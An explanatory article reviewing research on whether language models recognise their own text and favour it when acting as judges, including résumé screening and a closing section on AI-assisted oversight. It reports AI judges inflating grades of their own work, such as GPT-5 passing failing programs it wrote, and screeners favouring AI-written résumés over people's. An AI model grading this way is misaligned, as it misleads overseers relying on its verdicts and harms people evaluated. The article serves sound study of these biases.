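If a test mixes a model's text with human writing, the model can succeed just by recognizing AI writing in general. Success is much better evidence of self-recognition when the other texts come from other models, because the model then has to distinguish its own style from theirs.

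### Picking the best answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted the idea of bank security questions. They had ten models write questions whose answers should help a model identify itself. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose. After the researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, each model saw two, three or five of the remaining answers and had to choose its own.

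Guessing is right 50% of the time with two answers but 20% with five, so the raw scores aren't comparable. To convert them, the researchers assumed that each answer gets an internal score drawn from a standard bell curve, that the model's own answer gets a bonus of X, and that the model picks the highest score. With two answers,

accuracy = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. If X is 1, the model is right 76% of the time with two answers and about 49% with five, so those two results would indicate the same ability.

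Some models scored above 50% on this converted scale, but others scored well below it. A model that couldn't recognize its own answers would score about 50%, so that inability alone doesn't explain the low scores. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. In general, weaker models chose the answers of stronger ones. The overall pattern of choices stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer was better instead of which was the model's own. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the models were picking the best answer, whoever wrote it.

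A few questions let particular models identify their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because the model had opened its answer in a characteristic way, refused to answer or used unusual formatting. At most five of the ten models scored above 70% on any one question.

### One text and ten possible authors

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on single texts. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then judged all the texts, including its own.

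In one task, each model answered yes or no when asked if it had written a text. Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would score 90%. Most models did worse, averaging 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones.

A model can score below 90% accuracy and still have some ability to recognise its own text. Suppose a model labels as its own 80% of the texts it wrote and 20% of the others. Its accuracy is 80%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by always answering "no", but its balanced accuracy is also 80%, so it clearly has some ability. The F1 score is more informative here. It would be 44% for this model and 18% for one that always answered "yes". All ten real models scored below 30%, so any ability they had was much weaker than in the example.

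The models differed mainly in how often they labelled a text as their own. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never did, while GLM did so for nearly half of the texts.

In the other task, the model had to choose the author from a list of all ten models. The models were right about 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94.0% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those two families had written only 40% of the texts. This preference doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a judge that named only GPT and Claude models could still be right 40% of the time if it identified all of their texts correctly.

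In their written reasoning, four of the models often described GPT and Claude as top-tier models and linked good writing with them, which may explain the preference. Some errors may also have come from confusion about names, since a confused model could recognize its own style and still choose the wrong name. GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be a real option because OpenAI hadn't released it yet, and GLM identified itself as Claude in half of its replies when asked who it was.

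The yes-or-no task avoids the problem with names, but a model may answer "no" out of caution. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" on the grounds that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models not to recognise themselves, to avoid the appearance of self-consciousness.

Tests on computer code show the same differences in how readily models claim authorship. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), GPT-5 didn't claim any of 1,668 programs, while Grok and Gemini claimed between 58% and 97%, depending on the benchmark. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49.4% to 58.2%. Grok scored highest, on a benchmark where it claimed 89% of its own programs and 72% of other models' programs. Its answers apparently carried some information about which programs were its own, but a "yes" was usually weak evidence of authorship.

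### Six ways of asking the same models

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in six formats, using the same models and texts across formats. In four formats, they asked the models about the authorship of one text or a pair, shown either as outside material or as the model's own earlier turn. In the other two, they asked about the quality of one text or a pair, always shown as outside material. The models wrote summaries of how-to articles, answers to everyday chatbot requests, answers to sensitive questions, and code.

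Accuracy depended heavily on the format. When given pairs of texts as outside material, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more on all four kinds of text. When given one text at a time, most models scored much closer to 50%. The single-text scores are balanced accuracies, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%, whereas it would have scored 90% in Bai and colleagues' test.

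Test format explains much of the conflict between earlier studies. According to St. Amand and colleagues, the more positive studies mostly used pairs, often with human text as the alternative, while Bai and colleagues used single texts by other models. St. Amand and colleagues found that changing only the format can reduce a good score to near chance. They included no human text in their tests, so they couldn't measure how much its use contributed to the conflict.

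### Claiming text that looks good

St. Amand and colleagues also found what they call a quality heuristic, in which models tend to claim text as their own when they judge it to be good. They estimated each model's general quality from its Elo rating on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A higher rating means people prefer the model's answers more often.

For pairs shown as outside material, the average results fit a simple line:

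recognition accuracy ≈ 60% + 15 points × (judge's rating − other model's rating) / 100

A judge rated 100 points above the other model is therefore correct about 75% of the time. A judge rated 100 points below is correct about 45% of the time, so it picks the other model's text as its own more often than it picks the text it wrote. Across the four authorship formats, the rating gap accounts for 23% to 34% of the variation in a judge's accuracy on one kind of text.

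The quality question gives more direct evidence. When texts were shown in pairs, the models that most often identified their own text also most often rated it as better. Across the four kinds of text, R² was between 0.61 and 0.89, meaning that a straight line based on one measure accounts for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other. For single texts, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, but scores in that format cluster near 50%, which would make even a real connection harder to see.

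This correlation could also arise if models first recognised their own text and then preferred it. But that wouldn't explain why weaker models identify stronger models' text as their own. A judge that scores below 50% is choosing the other model's text more often than its own, and the quality heuristic predicts when this will happen.

### What remains when quality is equal

If a judge recognised its own text only by its quality, it should be right about half the time when the other model has the same rating. The table shows accuracy at equal ratings, estimated from the fitted lines.

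| Judge | Pair, outside material | One text, outside material | Pair, own earlier turns | One text, own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 56.0% | 49.9% | 59.9% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Average of all judges tested | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

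The last two columns cover fewer models, so the averages aren't strictly comparable. Still, some models seem to recognize their own text beyond what quality explains, at least when texts are shown in pairs. The ability also depends on whether texts are shown in pairs or singly. Qwen was the best of these judges on pairs of outside texts but close to guessing on single ones, while GPT-4.1 did better on single texts.

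St. Amand and colleagues also looked only at models within 20 rating points of each other. In paired comparisons of all the models, the correlation between a judge's rating and its recognition accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.80, depending on the kind of text. Among the closely matched models, it was between 0.03 and 0.27. This fits the idea that stronger models had done better largely because their texts were better. Some judges still scored above chance, but the sample was small and included many pairs of models from the same company.

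Models with equal overall ratings can still differ in quality on a particular task, such as writing code. The researchers also didn't control for length or correctness. A model that always writes the longest summaries could identify its own by choosing the longer text. Length is a real clue to authorship in that case, but it may disappear when someone asks for exactly 100 words. An earlier study by Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B was worse at recognizing its own text when the texts were the same length.

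### Training a model to recognize itself

St. Amand and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models to identify authorship correctly. Training in one format generally improved accuracy in the others, though by very different amounts. The trained models also chose their own text more often when asked which of two texts was better, with a median increase of 25 percentage points.

To see whether this would affect a real evaluation, the researchers had each model rank its own answers alongside those of other models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. After training on pairs of everyday chatbot answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Most other kinds of training had weaker or less consistent effects. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

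The researchers also trained models to claim a different model's text as their own, and the models then ranked that model's answers higher. GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked the answers of the larger GPT-OSS 120B 0.33 places higher.

St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that models prefer text they treat as their own. A simpler possibility is that, when the question changed to quality, the models kept choosing the style they had been rewarded for choosing in training. The shift was largest when the training task most resembled the judging task, as one would expect if this were true. A useful control would be to train a model to pick out the same texts under a neutral label, such as "source A". If its rankings shifted just as much, authorship would not be needed to explain the result.

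The study didn't measure whether the new rankings were less accurate. A judge that moves its own answers up could be correcting an earlier mistake, though there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Signals that the answers don't reveal

A model may have information about authorship that doesn't affect its answers. As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author from those numbers.

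Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, trained a probe to separate each model's own one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC news articles from human ones. It did so with an AUC of at least 98.6%, even when the model saw the summary without the article. This is impressive for such short texts, but the comparison was only with human text, so the probe may have learned to recognize AI writing in general. The training also used correct labels, which a chatbot doesn't have when someone asks whether it wrote an essay.

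Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains how a probe can succeed where the model itself fails. A classifier can recover information from a model's activations even when that information doesn't affect the model's answer. Laubrock gave small open models German texts and asked them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The table shows the results converted to AUC. The middle column is the median across models, and the last column is for the assistant-trained version of Qwen3 8B, one of the weaker judges.

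| Texts | Probe on activations | Qwen3 8B's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 83% | 29% |
| Newspaper articles | 97% | 24% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | 49% |

The figures for answers come from the probabilities the model gave to "AI" and "human". On the chats and articles, Qwen3 tended to rate human texts as more likely than AI texts to be AI-made, a problem that no change of threshold would fix.

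A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did about as well as the probes, with an AUC of about 89% on the chats. The probes' success therefore doesn't show that these models have any special ability to recognise AI writing, because the activations preserved information that was already in the vocabulary.

Larger models can also fail to identify their own text as AI-made, even when their confidence ratings help distinguish AI text from human text. In a pilot test, Laubrock asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 about chat messages each had written. GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-made, and Opus at most 14%. But Opus's confidence ratings separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC between 69% and 90%, depending on the prompt.

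Training can teach a model to use the information it has when it answers, but not always correctly. Laubrock fine-tuned one model with about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles. The AUC of its answers was then about 94% on newspaper articles from a different source and 84% on textbook summaries, but only 34% on chats, where guessing would give 50%. The features that marked AI news were apparently misleading in chat messages. So a model that scores poorly without training may still have the information, and a good score after training may not carry over to other kinds of text.

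### Recognition without being asked

Laubrock's test was about AI and human text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a signal that distinguishes a model's own text from that of other models. They measured entropy, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next word:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible word. If two words each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If the split is 95% to 5%, it is 0.20.

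Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some written by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models'. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The original version of Llama 3.1 70B, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, didn't show it.

A language model that recognises its own text does so partly because the words are usually ones it would have predicted. When researchers changed the activations that track how surprising the latest word was, the model's uncertainty changed too, which shows that it uses this information when predicting words.

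An experiment by G. and Lindsey suggests that Llama 3.1 70B detects tampering with its answer by comparing the answer with what it had been about to write. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the first words of the answer, "Haggis is", themselves. When asked afterward, the model often reported that the opening wasn't its own. The researchers then replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a prompt that specifically asked about haggis. The model stopped reporting the insertion, apparently because haggis now matched what it had been about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models check inserted text against their earlier intentions.

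This kind of check works only within the conversation where the model wrote the answer. If a teacher pastes an essay into a new chat, the model has no earlier intention to compare it with.

A model can also treat text as its own just because of where it appears in a conversation. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical text in a turn marked as the model's, in a user's turn, and in the system message, which holds the developer's instructions. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the model's own turn from the other two placements. Seven of those 13 could also identify the message as theirs, and no model without this distinction in its activations could do so. When the researchers removed the distinction from models that could identify their own turns, those models almost entirely stopped claiming the message.

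The model hadn't necessarily written the text in its turn. The mark on a message shows its role in the conversation, not who wrote it, so a genuine answer and a replacement would carry the same mark. This may be why the models in St. Amand and colleagues' study had such difficulty judging a single text in their own earlier turn.

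## Why models rate their own work highly

Developers use language models to grade answers, rank competing models and choose examples for further training. These models often grade their own answers along with those of others. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to pick the same texts whether they are asked which one is theirs or which one is better, so a model might be grading its own work generously.

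Self-preference bias is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output deserves. The bias is hard to measure because a good model should prefer its own answers to a bad model's.

### When a preference is deserved

Suppose a model compares its own answers to 100 questions with another model's, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct.

| | Chose its own answer | Chose the rival's answer | Total |
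|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer was correct | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| The rival's answer was correct | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The model chose its own answer 75 times, only five more than the 70 times that answer was correct, so its bias is weaker than a comparison with an even split would suggest. The net excess of five is ten undeserved wins minus five undeserved losses. To isolate undeserved wins, researchers look only at the second row, where the model chose its own wrong answer in 10 of 30 cases, or 33%.

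To fill in such a table, researchers need to know which answer is better. They can ask people, which is slow and expensive, or use math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. For open-ended questions, they can also use scores from models that wrote none of the answers.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models chose their own answer over an equally good one. Uninvolved models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a 10-point scale. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Several of the most capable judges strongly preferred their own answers.

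However, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point margin for treating two answers as equal, so some of the paired answers weren't equal. When a strong model's answer ties with a weaker model's on a noisy score, the strong model's answer is probably the better one, so this method may exaggerate the bias of strong models.

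### Bias or an honest mistake

Tasks with checkable answers avoid that problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used math problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven other models, and they saw each pair in both orders.

Models that were better at a task also judged it better and chose their own answers more often. Much of that preference was justified. On math problems where only one of the two answers being compared was correct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

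Both figures can be true because Qwen's answer was rarely wrong. If Qwen was wrong in 4 of 100 such cases, choosing its own answer in all four would hardly affect its overall record. The undeserved preference matters most on questions the model can't answer, where a user most needs the judge to be right.

The 86% could also have an innocent explanation. A model that calculates 42 when the correct answer is 48 will probably still treat 42 as correct when it acts as judge. It would then prefer any answer of 42, whoever wrote it.

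Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They define self-preference as the difference:

excess = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

where the alternative is the same better answer both times. In the example above, the judge chose its own wrong answer in 10 of 30 cases. If it also chose other models' wrong answers in 9 of the 30, the excess would be only 3 percentage points.

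Using 16 models and nine datasets, the researchers applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including one by Chen and colleagues. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Programming | 41.0% | 8.4 |
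| Llama 3.1 8B | Math | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen's 54.1% is lower than the earlier 86%, probably because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probabilities behind the judge's votes instead of counting verdicts.

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. This is strong evidence that most of what earlier studies measured was poor judgment on hard questions. But some large models still showed an excess of about 20 points. Those estimates are rough because strong models make few mistakes to study, and Qwen's figure comes from just 20 math problems.

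The control can also hide a judge's bias toward any text that resembles its own. Such a judge will favor another model's similar wrong answer too, so the subtraction will cancel the effect. A rival with a different style would still be at a disadvantage. According to the literature review in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier researchers found that judges favor models that behave like them.

### Twelve models checking one another's work

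In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked whether precise instructions prevent the bias. A rubric lists criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. A question like "Does the text contain no commas?" leaves much less room for favoritism than "Which text is better?"

Twelve models acted as both writers and judges on three benchmarks:

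- IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.
- LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests.
- HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria written by people, some of them subjective. A majority vote of five models served as the correct answer.

For each judge, the researchers took the criteria that its own output had failed and calculated how often it wrongly marked them as met. They divided this by the average rate for models from other families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

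On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest, at about 20. It wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38.0%, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B had a ratio of 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.8.

The other benchmarks showed much less bias. On IFEval, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and GPT-5's 1.47 was based on just seven mistakes. On HealthBench, six judges clearly favored themselves and four clearly did the opposite. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.54, and it raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models. That could change its place in a ranking of leading models. The reference vote included a model from every family, which probably hid some bias. Without the OpenAI model's vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67.

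GPT-5's ratio of 20 may partly reflect that a strong programmer's mistakes are subtle and any judge might miss them. The researchers therefore looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still between 5 and 12 times as likely to pass its own program, depending on the other model.

That means harder tests can't be the whole explanation, but GPT-5 may also have misread a problem when writing its program, in which case it would probably misread it again when judging the program. Another model's program might fail for a different reason that GPT-5 could detect. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to approve failing programs by GPT-oss-120B as those by unrelated models, which fits a shared misunderstanding at least as well as a preference for its own work. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give GPT-5 another model's program with the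 same error.

### Does the model recognize its own text?

One proposed explanation is that models rate their own text higher because they recognize it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) by changing how well models recognized their own text.

Before fine-tuning, all three models tested could pick out their own text more than half the time. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The researchers then trained models to recognize their own text better or worse, and the models' preference for that text rose and fell roughly linearly with their ability to recognize it. As a control, the researchers trained models on other properties of text that might explain the change.

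This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, because the same model's preference changes with its training. But the models may simply have kept choosing the style that training had rewarded, which could also explain St. Amand and colleagues' training results.

The models without extra training may not have had the bias at all. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiments with their control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries about half the time, but chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse, so its own preferences may have affected the result, but a strong self-preference should still have shown up.

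In the rubric study, Pombal and colleagues tested the link between self-recognition and self-preference without training any models. They asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs the models recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench, at 1.01 against 0.78, and too small on IFEval to rule out chance.

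This fits the recognition hypothesis, but cause and effect could run the other way. Models tend to identify text as their own when they rate it highly, so a judge that wrongly rates its program as correct may identify the program as its own for that reason. The test also can't explain the largest ratio in the study, GPT-5's, because GPT-5 wasn't among the nine models.

### Does the model prefer familiar wording?

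A second explanation is that models favor predictable text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning that the model assigns high probability to its words. A model that gives such text higher ratings would favor its own work even without recognizing it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 significantly favored its own text. They also found that models rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the model judging it had written it. They conclude that the bias comes from familiarity.

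If familiarity were the whole cause, the bias should disappear when a judge compares texts it finds equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues sorted the outputs into four groups by predictability, measured as perplexity. In the most predictable group, the self-preference ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. So familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias in judging code. It might explain it on the other two benchmarks, where there was little bias to begin with. The less predictable groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

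*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured the link between perplexity and preference when judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity would explain about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference in a linear model. Judges also favored English answers over Chinese ones of similar perplexity. These results suggest that predictability is one influence among several, although the study wasn't about self-preference.

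### Do length and style explain it?

Judges often favor long answers, so a model that writes long ones could appear to favor itself. In the rubric study, length mattered most for code. Self-preference was absent for the shortest quarter of each judge's own programs, with a ratio of 0.90, and strongest for the longest quarter, at 5.32. On HealthBench the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. Pombal and colleagues suggest that long outputs are harder to check. A long program also gives a model more room to repeat its own misunderstanding.

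Style is harder to isolate, because a rewrite that changes a text's style may also change its quality. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having judges rate choices instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, so none of the wording was their own. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

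The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so the gap may not reflect a strong bias. One of the Qwen models rated its own selections 0.90 points lower than the rest.

After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, but this was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed the bias to differ between judges. The judges differed widely, so an average near zero doesn't show that every judge was fair.

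The result fits the idea that self-preference depends on a model's wording, but it can't show whether style or familiarity is responsible, because the task removed both. Chae and colleagues present it as evidence against the familiarity explanation, but this evidence is weak because a model may often choose a particular set of sentences without finding their wording more predictable.

### What happens when the judge is told who wrote it?

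In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues added labels. They paired selections by the judge with selections by other models that the judge had rated about equally. They showed each selection separately, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with "another language model". Half of the labels were false.

Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher on the 7-point scale when the selections were labeled as their own than when the same selections were labeled as another model's. The true source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labeled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another model's.

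The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

This is the clearest demonstration that authorship itself can affect a score, because only the label changed. The effect doesn't explain bias in blind tests, which have no labels. It matters more when a model revises its own draft, because the model can see from the conversation that it wrote the draft.

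### Résumés, and the preference for AI writing

A model's bias toward its own writing can affect people as well as rankings of models. Many job applicants use chatbots to write their résumés, and many employers use similar models to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines what happens when the applicant and the employer use the same model.

The researchers started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before chatbots were common. For each résumé, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the document, within a set length range. The model then compared its summary with the person's and chose which was stronger. Both summaries described the same candidate, so they differed only in presentation.

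After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models favored their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's 82-point gap means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, had gaps of 28 and 12 points.

Software can't measure everything that makes a summary good, so part of the gap may reflect better writing. The researchers also hired 18 people to compare some of the summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own versions even when people preferred the human-written ones. Only three people judged each type of comparison, but the result suggests that the models' preferences differ from people's.

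The researchers also simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human-written and an AI-written version of five candidates' résumés, and the model chose four of the ten. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere in the study, such percentages are differences between the AI and human shares of the model's choices. If that is also true here, 60% means AI versions took 80% of the places and human versions 20%, or about 3.2 of the four places for AI.

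The advantage would probably be smaller in a real applicant pool. In the simulation, every human-written résumé competed with an AI version describing the same qualifications, so writing could decide the outcome. Real applicants differ in experience, which should matter more than writing.

Much of what Xu, Li and Jiang call self-preference looks like a preference for AI writing in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the gaps were far smaller. After the adjustment for writing quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way.

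A direct test would have GPT-4o choose between a person's summary and DeepSeek's. If the gap were still around 80 points, applicants who didn't use a chatbot would be at a serious disadvantage, but it would hardly matter which one the others used. Asking a chatbot to polish an existing summary might be enough to avoid the disadvantage, since some of the raw gaps still exceeded 90 points in a second version of the experiment, where the models only revised the human text.

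Researchers don't seem to have run a comparable test with images. It would need pairs of photographs and AI pictures of the same subjects, and people's ratings of their quality. Without those ratings, a judge that chose the AI picture might just be choosing the sharper or better composed one.

### What reduces the bias

Hiding the author's name may do little to stop models from favoring their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer unexpectedly reduced this bias, by about 8%.

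That seems to conflict with the label experiment, where "your own selection" raised scores. One possible reason is that a model doesn't always recognize its own name. In Bai and colleagues' self-recognition test, GPT-5's responses expressed doubt that "gpt-5" existed. Removing labels such as "your previous answer" therefore still makes sense, but a judge can favor its own text without them.

Someone could also disguise the text itself by replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing it. Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the reading-comprehension task from an earlier study of this method. Two of three models had no excess self-preference and the third had 6.5 points, so there was little bias for a disguise to remove.

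Xu, Li and Jiang tried two other remedies. In one, they told the judge not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. In the other, they let the judge vote alongside two very small Llama models that had shown little self-preference. The last column shows the calculated result if those two models had voted by coin toss.

| Judge | Original gap | Told to ignore the source | Voting with two small models | Voting with two coin tosses |
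|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction takes no extra effort and helped every judge, though only Llama improved greatly. The vote reduced the gap more, but adding two random votes to the judge's would have achieved most of that reduction. Two random votes always halve the gap. Half the time they cancel out and the judge decides, and the rest of the time they agree and outvote the judge at random. They also make the judge worse at finding the better résumé, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the vote was fairer to good candidates.

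A panel of capable judges is more promising. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among the largest models from each of five families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4.2. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its failed programs probably convinced the other judges too, and self-preference is unlikely to explain most of the remaining 4.2. On IFEval, the panel was at least as accurate as its members, but none of the reductions in self-preference was statistically significant.

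A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. If every judge favors polished AI prose, a panel of five will still reject a plainly written résumé. Leaving a model and its relatives off the panel that grades its work would remove self-preference in the strict sense, but it wouldn't remove this shared bias.

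Detailed criteria reduce self-preference somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own work much more when comparing two answers directly than when using a rubric, but scoring each answer on a scale worked about as well as the rubric. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers separately on several qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. In the medical study, however, removing the rubric did not weaken the bias, so the rubric wasn't its cause.

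Studies disagree on whether letting a judge reason before answering reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after reasoning, and that long reasoning helped most. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, with some Qwen models becoming more biased. In the rubric study, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

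Part of this disagreement may come from the measures. If reasoning removes a larger share of a judge's mistakes about other models' work than about its own, the ratio between the two error rates can rise even as both fall. For example, if a judge's rate of undeserved passes falls from 40% to 20% for its own work and from 40% to 12% for other models' work, the ratio of the first rate to the second rises from 1 to about 1.7. Users would get better verdicts overall, but the judge would be less fair to other models.

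Researchers can also try to change the judge's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads. This method, called steering, compares activations from biased and unbiased verdicts, then adds or subtracts the difference while the model is judging. It requires access to the model's internals and a correct identification of the biased verdicts. If most of the verdicts labeled biased are ordinary mistakes on hard questions, as Roytburg and colleagues found, steering may change how the model handles uncertainty without removing the real self-preference.

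## What this means for using AI to check AI

AI-assisted oversight is the use of AI systems to check the work or conduct of other AI systems, for example by grading their answers or reviewing their code. Anyone who has watched a chatbot vouch for a fake video may doubt that it can work. The argument for that doubt goes roughly like this:

1. AI judges often can't tell whether AI made a piece of media.
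2. A judge that can't recognize AI output can't reliably find what is wrong with it.
3. AI-assisted oversight depends on AI judges finding what is wrong with AI output.
4. So AI-assisted oversight is unreliable.

Premise 1 is true for video, and whether it is true for images depends on the generator, but it is false for the best judges of ordinary English prose. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, which treats two different tasks as one.

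### Finding the maker and finding the fault

People who use one AI system to check another's work usually know that the work came from AI. A developer who asks one model to review another's code, for example, already knows that AI wrote it, so a review that only identified the code as AI-generated would not help.

A judge can also find a fault in an item without knowing who made the item. Checking the arithmetic exposed most of the AI-made receipts, and the same check would catch a wrong sum on a receipt that a person typed. Claude Opus 5.5 recognizes nearly all fully AI-written documents, but this doesn't show that it would notice a false date in one, because knowing that an AI wrote a document doesn't reveal the document's errors.

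As generators improve and their output comes to resemble human work, there is less evidence of whether an AI produced it. The mathematical limit on detection doesn't apply to checking answers, because a wrong sum on a receipt is wrong however natural the receipt looks. However, the faults that remain in a better model's work may still be harder to find.

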